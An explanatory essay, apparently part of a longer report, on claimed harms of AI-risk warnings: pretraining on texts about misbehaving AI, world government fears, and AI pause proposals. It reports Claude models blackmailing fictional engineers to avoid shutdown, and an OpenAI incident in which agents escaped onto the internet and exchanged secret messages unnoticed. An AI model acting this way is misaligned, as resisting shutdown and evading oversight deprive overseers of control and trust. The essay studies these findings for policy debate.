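The effect of the hostile text after later training depended on when it appeared in pretraining. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target. When the hostile text came only at the end of pretraining, its effect survived later training.

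The first two rows give the most relevant comparison for judging real warnings, because the other models read artificial documents in concentrated doses. Removing the ordinary discussion of AI cut harmful choices by 14 percentage points. After later training, the gap shrank to between 4 and 10 points, depending on the standing instructions the model received. The effect is real but modest, and the AI safety movement can't account for all of it, since the filter removed news, research, films and novels together.

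The baseline score of 45% may reflect confusion more than malice. The researchers presented each two-option question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%, and the model trained on ordinary text favored one answer position more heavily than the other models did. The 74% score is harder to explain by confusion. The researchers trained each version only once and did not use the reinforcement learning that leading companies now rely on.

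Anthropic has evidence from larger models. In earlier tests, its Claude models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that safety training based mostly on chat had not prepared the model for such situations, so it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. The model also behaved better in one test when the scenario named the AI Claude, which fits that explanation. The researchers thought these expectations most likely came from science fiction, and Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" in a statement quoted by The Next Web (2026).

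Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AI, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But this doesn't prove that bad stories caused the blackmail, just as aspirin curing a headache doesn't prove that a lack of aspirin caused it. A science-fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article argued instead that avoiding shutdown and gaining power help with almost any goal, so a capable AI would work this out without any stories. The other study can't settle that question because its small models weren't capable enough to pursue complicated plans.

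### Whether the answer is to say less

If warnings do teach AI to misbehave, developers can leave such texts out of the training data while people go on reading them. It would achieve little for the writers to stop publishing warnings, because decades of novels and films about murderous machines would remain online. It would also deprive regulators, voters and other researchers of information they need.

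Filtering training data also carries risks. *Position* (2026) argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a censor's toolkit. It points out that a model cannot produce information missing from its pretraining unless someone supplies it later. A government could use the same technique to suppress facts it dislikes. The paper's example of politically shaped training data is the "mainstream values corpus" that China's *People's Daily* developed to reflect what party leaders consider safe. Anyone who filters a public dataset may also influence models whose developers don't know about the filtering.

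A narrow filter is easier to defend. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, told Transformer that if descriptions of security measures were removed from training data, an AI would have to work out how to evade them itself and would make mistakes that people could catch. Developers could also label stories of harmful AI as bad and train the model not to draw on them. Such labels might work even if they missed many examples, whereas a filter has to catch roughly 90% of them, according to Transformer.

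Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones in the small models, as the table shows, and it lowered average scores on general ability tests by only 2 to 4 percentage points. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that includes an AI takeover, has answered the charge against stories like it by proposing to give AI a million stories about well-behaved AI. The type of story may matter. General fiction about kindly machines helped the small models much less than documents about specific dilemmas, although Kutasov and colleagues got good results from fiction with larger models.

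Both remedies relied heavily on the writing that supposedly causes the problem. Tice and colleagues built their examples of good behaviour around scenarios from safety essays, podcasts and *AI 2027* itself, and many of those examples show an AI considering the harmful option before rejecting it. Anthropic had to find the blackmail before it could address it, and it published what it found. Its *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in that test.

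## Fear of catastrophe as a route to world government

The largest harm critics attribute to warnings about AI is that frightened people might accept a world government strong enough to stop dangerous technology, and then never be able to get rid of it. Critics most readily cite Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is more hedged than they tend to suggest.

### The urn of inventions

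Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity hasn't drawn one yet to luck, and humanity can't put a ball back once it has been drawn.

Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could make one from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide, and no threat of punishment would deter them.

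The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. The threshold for devastation, which is far short of an existential catastrophe, is the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

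Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Policing that can stop anyone, anywhere, in advance |
| Safe first strike | A few powerful states gain by using a destructive technology | An authority that can restrain states |
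| Worse global warming | Many people each do slight damage that adds up to disaster | Rules that every state has to enforce |
| Surprising strangelets | A technology with a hidden danger causes a disaster by accident | More caution, if everyone exercises it |

In a note, Bostrom treats a race to superintelligence as a variant of the safe first strike. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a more reckless rival. Because that danger comes from a few powerful organisations, preventing it requires agreement between governments much more than cameras in people's homes.

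Bostrom imagines a surveillance system for a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. Officers in "patriot monitoring stations" would check anything suspicious and could send a drone or the police. If the system cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output.

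He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says "almost nothing about the potential downsides" of stronger policing and global governance, and tells readers not to infer that the objections are weak. The hypothesis gives a reason in favour of both, but he "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories. He also warns that if a bad enough ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress".

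Other passages are less reassuring. Bostrom writes that a single dominant superpower able to impose order in an emergency would be enough for the hypothesis. He also thinks that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting, and that a surveillance system might have to be in place before it is needed, because there could be only hours of warning.

The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups can do more and more damage, the trend that makes many people take the idea seriously. He has yet to see data showing it for guns, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that extreme but very unlikely scenarios are a poor basis for policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law.

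### Why a world tyranny might last

Another economist, Bryan Caplan, described the danger eleven years earlier in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Totalitarian governments, such as Stalin's, Hitler's and Mao's, try to remake human nature by force. None lasted very long in that form, and Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or just luck.

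He thinks it was mostly luck. Hitler fell only because he lost a war. Stalin and Mao held power very securely until they died, even while millions starved. Their systems softened because later leaders, such as Khrushchev and Deng, were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Those leaders could also see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can shut out the rest of the world, as North Korea has, but then it stagnates, and its neighbours may eventually overwhelm it.

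A totalitarian world state would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no better country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

Caplan thinks better surveillance would make dissent easier to root out, but he doubts that it would make totalitarian regimes last longer, because they already kept whole nations in fear by jailing a few thousand people a year. The threat to them came from hidden sceptics inside the ruling party. He therefore worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep sceptics out of power, and about medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

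Caplan describes a "particularly scary scenario" in which "overblown doomsday worries become the rationale for world government". He expects this to happen gradually. Countries might sign a broad environmental treaty, press the hold-outs to join, and set up an agency with so much influence over their economies that it grew into a political union, much as the European Economic Community became the European Union. He concedes that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil, but he objects that people have usually overestimated the problems they thought intolerable.

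Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government emerges within the next thousand years, and then lasts at least another thousand, at 5%. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. These are guesses, as he says, but they allow a rough estimate of a policy's risk. Each percentage point that a policy adds to the chance of a single world state adds about a quarter of a point to the risk of lasting totalitarianism. If lasting totalitarianism and an AI catastrophe are equally bad, a treaty that cut the risk of catastrophe by 3 points would be worth having unless it raised the chance of a world state by more than 12 points. In a post for Econlib (2008), Caplan wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility of a totalitarian world government.

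### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel puts a similar argument in religious terms. In an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, he discussed two works of fiction from the early 1900s in which the Antichrist, the great deceiver of Christian prophecy, comes to rule the world. Neither work convincingly explains how he does it. Thiel thinks that, now that apocalyptic weapons have been invented, the Antichrist would do it by talking about Armageddon all the time and promising "peace and safety".

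The interviewer quoted Bostrom's paper as a recent example of such talk. Thiel replied that stopping anyone from programming dangerous AI would mean having to "monitor every keystroke everywhere", and he compared a world state to East Germany with no escape. He said people should worry about both catastrophe and world government, but much more about world government, because nobody else was worrying about it. He also thought a society without growth would turn nasty and authoritarian as people fought over a fixed amount of wealth.

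Thiel named his opponents in four lectures in San Francisco in 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government to stop science. Gizmodo reports that he said in the opening lecture that this century's Antichrist would be a Luddite, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He has since lectured on the subject in Rome and, in September 2026, in Nashville, according to Causeur's *L’Antéchrist, c’est les autres*.

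This is unfair to Bostrom, who regards a complete halt to technological development as an existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky does want a worldwide ban, but on advanced AI rather than on science.

Fortune (2026) objects that treating AI safety researchers as followers of an apocalyptic figure turns a policy disagreement into a cosmic one. That could make compromise harder and is itself a way of frightening people. The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?* points out that Palantir, which Thiel co-founded, supplies the American government with surveillance technology. The irony doesn't refute his argument, but it shows that governments can acquire the tools of tyranny for reasons unconnected with AI risk.

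### The argument without the theology

Thiel's argument doesn't need a deceiver, or even anyone who wants to rule the world. It can be put in five steps:

1. People come to fear that AI will cause a catastrophe.
2. They conclude that only a ban that holds everywhere can prevent it, and they get one.
3. Enforcing the ban takes a world government that can watch everyone.
4. The government becomes a tyranny, or a tyrant captures it.
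5. Nobody can remove it, because no independent countries are left.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made this argument briefly in 2023 as one of several objections to pausing AI development. She thought governments were unlikely to agree on a global ban. If they did, she argued, enforcing it would require a global government, which would greatly raise the risk of permanent tyranny. She counted such tyranny as an existential catastrophe.

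The chain could matter even if it is unlikely to reach the last step. If each of the last four steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of permanent tyranny would be about 6%, slightly above Caplan's overall estimate. But several of the steps look less likely than that.

The nuclear age is the best test of whether fear produces world government. In a 1946 film, Americans heard that the choice was "one world or none", and many of the scientists who built the bomb wanted international control of atomic energy. An arms race followed, peaking at about 70,000 warheads. Bostrom cites this failure as a reason to doubt that countries will cooperate in time against the next danger. It is also evidence against Thiel's prediction, because the fear was intense, well founded and shared by both sides, yet no world state formed. Fear can just as easily lead governments to race.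 The Manhattan Project began partly because scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first.

Thiel has also made a complaint that fits badly with this one. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2026, he argued that Pope Leo XIV's call for stronger international regulation of AI would influence Americans but not the Chinese, and so would slow only one side, according to *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026). A rule that China ignores might well harm the United States, but it can't be the basis of a world government. Both complaints can be true only of different policies, or of the same policy at different times.

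### Whether a treaty would be enough

The third step, from a ban to a world government, needs the most support. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a ban by treaty in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest making it illegal to own more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Larger collections would have to be kept where observers from several member countries could check that nobody was using them to build more powerful AI. Publishing research on more powerful and efficient AI methods would also be illegal. If a country built a forbidden data centre despite diplomacy and warnings, the members would have to be willing to destroy it, by sabotage or air strikes if necessary.

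This would be a very demanding treaty, but not a world government. The member countries would keep their own armies, taxes, courts and elections, and each could watch the others for cheating. Countries that refused to sign would have less freedom, since the members would claim the right to bomb them over this one issue. A few strong states would therefore hold power over the rest, but they would remain rivals, and Caplan thinks rivalry between states keeps tyranny from lasting.

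Arms control offers some precedents. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. Members can leave with three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, which Bostrom attributes partly to treaties and other efforts against proliferation. The Chemical Weapons Convention sends inspectors into commercial chemical plants. The IAEA has existed since 1957 without becoming the kind of political union that Caplan feared from an environmental agency.

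The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares much of Thiel's fear but rejects the inference. It argues that people could not escape a world government's bad policies by moving elsewhere, that such a government might become totalitarian, and that the world can solve its problems without one.

AI would be harder to control than nuclear or chemical weapons, though. A country that broke the ban might become enormously rich, and the technology may get cheaper. Another writer in the debate Belrose contributed to suggested that training human-level AI might eventually take about 10²⁴ calculations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a ban made chips ten times as expensive, progress at that rate would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. Better algorithms could do it sooner. By one estimate, the computing power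 needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months, which is fast enough to offset a tenfold price increase in about two and a half years.

In Bostrom's terms, AI would then move from the safe-first-strike category to the easy-nukes category. Inspectors can watch a few hundred data centres without watching the public, but they would have to watch the public too if a dangerous system could run on a home computer. The writer who made these estimates concluded, with some uncertainty, that maintaining a ban for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

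Yudkowsky and Soares's restrictions on research partly address this problem, but they are also the part of the proposal that should worry civil libertarians most. Eight advanced chips cost a few hundred thousand dollars in 2024, so the hardware limit would affect few private individuals, but a ban on publishing ideas could reach any university or online forum. If the treaty also stopped companies from making better chips, computing would get cheaper more slowly and inspectors could leave most people alone for longer. The effect on private individuals therefore depends heavily on how long the ban has to last.

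Whether fear of catastrophe leads to world government may also depend on how soon governments start preparing. Peter Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that they can preserve the ability to restrain AI later at relatively small cost now, but that the opportunity may be disappearing. Bostrom similarly argues that a carefully designed surveillance system begun in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism if it replaced a worse one that governments would otherwise build in a panic. He suggests, for instance, requiring several independent parties to approve the system's operation, but he doesn't claim to know how likely such safeguards are to work.

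### Tyranny without a treaty

A world without a ban could also end in permanent tyranny. By 2006, Bostrom had suggested that a breakthrough in AI might let one country or group of countries subjugate the rest. Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could monopolize such a breakthrough for long enough.

But AI could help a dictatorship last even if it never controlled the whole world. If Caplan is right about why totalitarian regimes ended, a dictator needs loyal successors and some way of keeping up with freer countries. AI might help with both. It could screen officials for hidden doubts, or replace officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. A closed country with its own capable AI researchers would also need fewer ideas from abroad, so it could stay closed without stagnating. A ban on the most advanced systems might therefore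 prevent some tyrannies, even if enforcing it made another kind more likely.

Whether a ban on AI led to totalitarianism would depend largely on whom it restrained. Caplan thinks the safest approach to technologies that could entrench a dictatorship is to leave individuals free and scrutinise governments heavily. He estimates that cheap genetic screening for personality would lower the risk of lasting world totalitarianism from 5% to 3% if parents were free to use it, but raise it to 10% under extensive government regulation. An AI ban that exempted governments' own secret laboratories would be dangerous for the same reason, since it would leave the technology to the people best placed to become tyrants. Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty would have foreign observers monitor government data centres too, which makes the treaty safer in this respect but governments much harder to persuade to sign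 it.

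## The proposal to pause or ban advanced AI

A ban on advanced AI could do harm even if it never led to tyranny. It might delay cures for people who are dying now, and it might leave the world less ready for powerful AI when it came.

### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Later proposals call for longer restrictions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a treaty that would limit the size of training runs, track advanced chips and restrict dangerous research until developers could build superintelligence safely. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data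 Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, recommends a joint American and Chinese slowdown that would postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules and a review process. The pause could last months or decades, depending on how quickly the agency acted. Individuals who broke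 the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them.

The ban is broader than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most definitions require AI to be far better than people, but this one, read literally, covers AI about as capable as a person, and perhaps some models already on sale.

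### What waiting costs people alive today

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, answers that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people already die every day. Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for severe heart disease, where the operation might kill the patient at once but the untreated illness will kill fairly soon.

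His paper takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. Suppose superintelligence cured diseases and reversed ageing, so that everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be around 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence had a probability x of killing everybody at once, people could expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 whenever x is below about 97%. If success only raised the remaining 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

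In general, launching now beats never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400 in the main example), and q₀ and q₁ measure how good life is in each period. If life also became twice as good, the two thresholds would rise to about 99% and 67%.

Doubts about the medicine lower the main threshold less than one might expect. If survivors had only a one in ten chance of getting the 1,400 years, and otherwise lived as long as they would have anyway, the threshold would still be 77%. Caring less about the distant future lowers it more. At a discount rate of 3% a year, Bostrom's medium value, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 years now and an expected 40 are worth about 18, so the threshold falls to 44%.

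### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after making AI safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed share each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. In his model, the wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk today and r is the continuous rate at which it falls. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now. The table applies it to several cases. A fall of 10% means that a tenth of the remaining risk disappears each year, so a risk of 50% becomes 45%.

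| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk is 20% now | Wait if risk is 50% now | Wait if risk is 80% now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow safety progress can make waiting pointless. If a 50% risk shrinks by a hundredth each year, a year's delay lowers it only to 49.5%, and one person in forty dies during that year. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits make sense when the risk is high and falls at a steady, moderate rate.

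The model can support a long pause. Under it, someone who puts the risk at 50% and expects it to fall by 10% a year should want a nine-year pause, far longer than the one requested in the 2023 letter. But the model almost never supports a permanent ban. Even someone who puts the risk at 99% and expects it to fall by 1% a year should launch after about 35 years, when the risk is 69%. Bostrom's exception is an extremely high risk that hardly falls at all, in which case the best choice under the model is never to launch.

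However, the model probably overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, chosen to give a life expectancy of 40 years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, less than 1% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die several decades from now. Using a death rate of 1% lengthens the wait from nine years to about 17 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 8%.

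Discounting usually lengthens the wait too, because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add. At 3% a year, the original nine-year wait becomes about eleven. But if life after superintelligence would be far better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the wait, since an impatient person wants the better life sooner. Bostrom also allows for people who value an extra decade more when they have few years left. Few people, for example, would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. This allowance makes the model more cautious, but most of the recommended delays remain modest.

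### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom doubts that safety improves at a constant rate. Before anyone has built AGI, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess what AGI will be like. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it in their work. He therefore expects very rapid progress then for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and a slowdown after that as the easier problems run out.

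A month of waiting may improve safety most if it comes just after AGI becomes possible and before anyone deploys it widely. In many versions of Bostrom's model, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that point quickly, even faster than companies would by themselves, and then pause for a few months or years.

He gives sensible reasons for expecting this burst of progress, but he assumes its size. His model also puts all the danger at the moment of launch, but an AI might escape while its developers are still testing it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, describes an incident at OpenAI, disclosed in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 AI agents found their own way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. The company took nearly two weeks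 to notice. If a much more capable system did this, testing it would be no safer than launching it.

Medical progress could justify a longer pause. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without AGI, waiting 50 years would cause no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does now. Some readers complained that he never estimates how likely such progress is. He agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make long delays acceptable, but said that progress had been slow.

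### Whose interests count

In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom reached a very different conclusion about delay, which was that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would justify waiting ten million years. He estimated that our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars, that each could support 10¹⁰ people, and that every second of delay in settling them therefore loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives. Even so, a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the lives that extinction would.

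In the 2026 model, cutting the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% is worth a delay of about five and a half months for people alive today, or about 14 months with the more realistic death rate. Both papers weigh the risk of extinction against the losses from delay, but their answers differ by a factor of millions because the later paper leaves out everyone not yet born.

Many people presumably hold a view somewhere in between. One reader of the 2026 paper suggested asking how much longer people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the case with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait would grow from nine years to nearly 20, and the risk at launch would drop from 19% to 6%. A fairly small concern for future people therefore changes the recommendation a lot.

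The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's model leaves out future people. He accuses Bostrom of making a case for haste that he can disown by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. He also thinks the model misdescribes living people, because many of them care about what happens after their deaths. Häggström expects that an average person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

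Bostrom replied to similar criticism online that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. He regards it as one component of a more complicated view, and thinks philosophers should work out what each component implies. He added that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future generations, whom they often leave in debt. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and that countries plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste. The critic seems right, and the reader's calculation shows why this matters. Bostrom also conceded that people may quote his paper as a general argument for speed, though he says it supports no particular policy.

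Häggström's remaining objection is about consent. A heart patient decides whether to risk their own life, but whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he suggests requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. In the online discussion, Bostrom said that the processes deciding the outcome would probably be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, and that the useful question was how people might nudge them. This may be realistic, but it doesn't justify letting a few companies risk everyone's lives.

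A pause also raises a problem of consent. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so a long pause might sacrifice them for the sake of the young and comfortable. Nobody has asked the world's population to choose between the risks of an early launch and those of a long pause. PauseAI (2024) cites polls in which 64% to 69% of Americans supported a pause, but that support doesn't show that they would give up a chance of a 1,400-year life.

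### Whether a pause would weaken safety research

In her 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose focused less on her worry about a global ban and tyranny, discussed earlier, than on other dangers. She thought a realistic pause would cover only some countries and would do harm in three ways.

One of her objections was that a pause would slow safety research. Engineers make complicated systems safe by testing them, finding faults and trying again. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would confine researchers to models she thought they could already align pretty well. She described the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as an accidental pause, when safety researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study and produced mostly theory, much of which she considered misleading.

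Supporters of a pause answer that it would limit how capable new models could be without stopping experiments on existing ones. Researchers could study the same models for years without pressure to release the next product. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes such a plan, in which an arms-control agreement slows the race while work on aligning and controlling AI continues.

Extra years with current models are valuable if a safety method that works on one generation of models will also work on the next. Otherwise, those years may teach researchers little about the future models they are worried about.

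Events since 2023 support Belrose's argument about testing but not her optimism about the results. Anthropic found both Claude's tendency to blackmail and the remedy for it by testing models built after GPT-4, so a long pause would have delayed both findings. But Belrose also wrote that it was hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned, and that alignment research was making great strides. Although researchers had plenty of stronger models to study during three years without a pause, OpenAI's agents still broke out of their restrictions.

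### A sudden jump when the pause ends

Belrose also feared that when a pause ended, AI capabilities might jump so far that nobody would have time to find and correct mistakes. Most proposals in 2023 would have stopped the training of large models but not the development of better chips. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, companies could immediately use the accumulated improvement, which people call an overhang.

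The size of the overhang depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. At the same rate, a six-month pause would increase the computing power that a given budget could buy by only about 15%, while a five-year pause would quadruple it. Better algorithms would add to the overhang if researchers kept developing them. A pause that stopped only the largest training runs would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

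Overhangs appear to be uncommon in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for a steady trend, then a pause, then a rapid return to the trend. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 as the Second World War diverted industry to other work, while engines kept improving. Significant progress resumed only in 1963 and was extremely fast for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend line and soon stalled again. AI may be an exception. A reader of AI Impacts pointed out that progress in many technologies depends on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

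A pause could also restrict hardware. Sanders's data centre bill would stop companies from building new facilities, though chips would still improve. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a more drastic safeguard from Kokotajlo's group. If the agreement between America and China collapsed, each would destroy the computing capacity the other had built since signing it. They could do this with remote kill switches, or by putting new data centres in third countries, where destroying them would be less likely to start a war. This would greatly reduce the overhang if it worked, but each government would have to let its main rival disable some of its most valuable infrastructure.

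Nobody paused, so nobody has tested Belrose's prediction directly. She also expected AI to progress gradually if nobody interrupted it, and companies have released a long series of models, most of them a moderate improvement on the last. But if releases come quickly enough, developers can still have too little time to correct mistakes between them.

### Work that moves abroad or underground

Third, Belrose worried that a pause would push development toward less careful people. Illegal laboratories in countries that paused could rent computers in countries that didn't. The researchers who cared least about safety would be the most willing to move to foreign employers, and other governments would invest heavily to get ahead. The countries that had paused might even be tempted to go to war to protect the pause.

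Supporters usually reply that they aren't asking one country to stop alone. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which the supporter keeps explaining that they want a pause that binds China too, and the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral one. It quotes PauseAI, which wants a treaty that China signs, and Yudkowsky, who writes that no country should stop alone and fall behind. It also quotes David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests and wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then America and China, then everyone else.

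The reply is fair to those advocates, but its claim that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause is too strong. PauseAI wrote in 2024 that individual countries "can and should" pause now, especially the United States, though it added that a long pause would have to be global. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also stop American companies immediately, while only directing the government to seek agreements with other countries and to use measures such as export controls against superintelligence abroad. In an exchange about a similar idea, Belrose objected that calling a national pause a "stop-gap" doesn't ensure that a global one will follow.

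A treaty would also need enough countries to comply with it. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, compared an AI ban to efforts to eliminate tax havens. Most governments would like them gone, but they survive because each one profits from attracting other countries' capital. A country that developed AI while others held back might gain far more than a tax haven does. A researcher who has studied technologies that countries chose not to pursue disagreed. The researcher argued that innovation requires wealth, educated people, investment and the rule of law, and that countries that flout international rules tend not to attract it. Preventing an invention may therefore be easier than stopping its spread, because nobody yet has a working design to copy.

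Kokotajlo's group thinks that countries could check each other's compliance. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and monitoring equipment might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new one. A secret project using smuggled chips would fall behind the projects that everyone could see. Critics reply that a pause would encourage research into more efficient methods, and that this research would be easier to hide because it needs billions of dollars but not the largest data centres. Supporters doubt that a pause would add much incentive, since companies already profit from any improvement in efficiency. The supporters may be right at first and the critics later, since any long ban gets harder to enforce as algorithms improve.

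### Pauses that never end

Some moratoriums on research end fairly soon. Scientists agreed to one on recombinant DNA in 1974 and later lifted it. The American government began one in 2014 on research that makes viruses more dangerous, and later lifted it too. Others become permanent bans. A 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and restrictions on human cloning show no sign of ending.

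Barnett feared that an AI pause would join the second group. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that laws would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years without setting an end date. Governments could openly pass an indefinite ban or keep extending a temporary one. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a complete phase-out. Rules could also become so strict that they worked as a ban. Companies in the United States may legally build nuclear plants, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

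A pause on AI might be especially hard to end because nobody knows how to prove that a system is safe. If the main fear is that an AI could hide its intentions, passing a test may not reassure anyone. The overhang would also grow each year, making it more frightening to end the pause. Bostrom adds that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait a little longer.

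Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, was more doubtful that governments could sustain a delay. In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he put the chance of holding off AGI for very long at between 1% and 10%, assuming it isn't very hard to build. This doesn't necessarily contradict Barnett, whose estimate includes delays of just over ten years.

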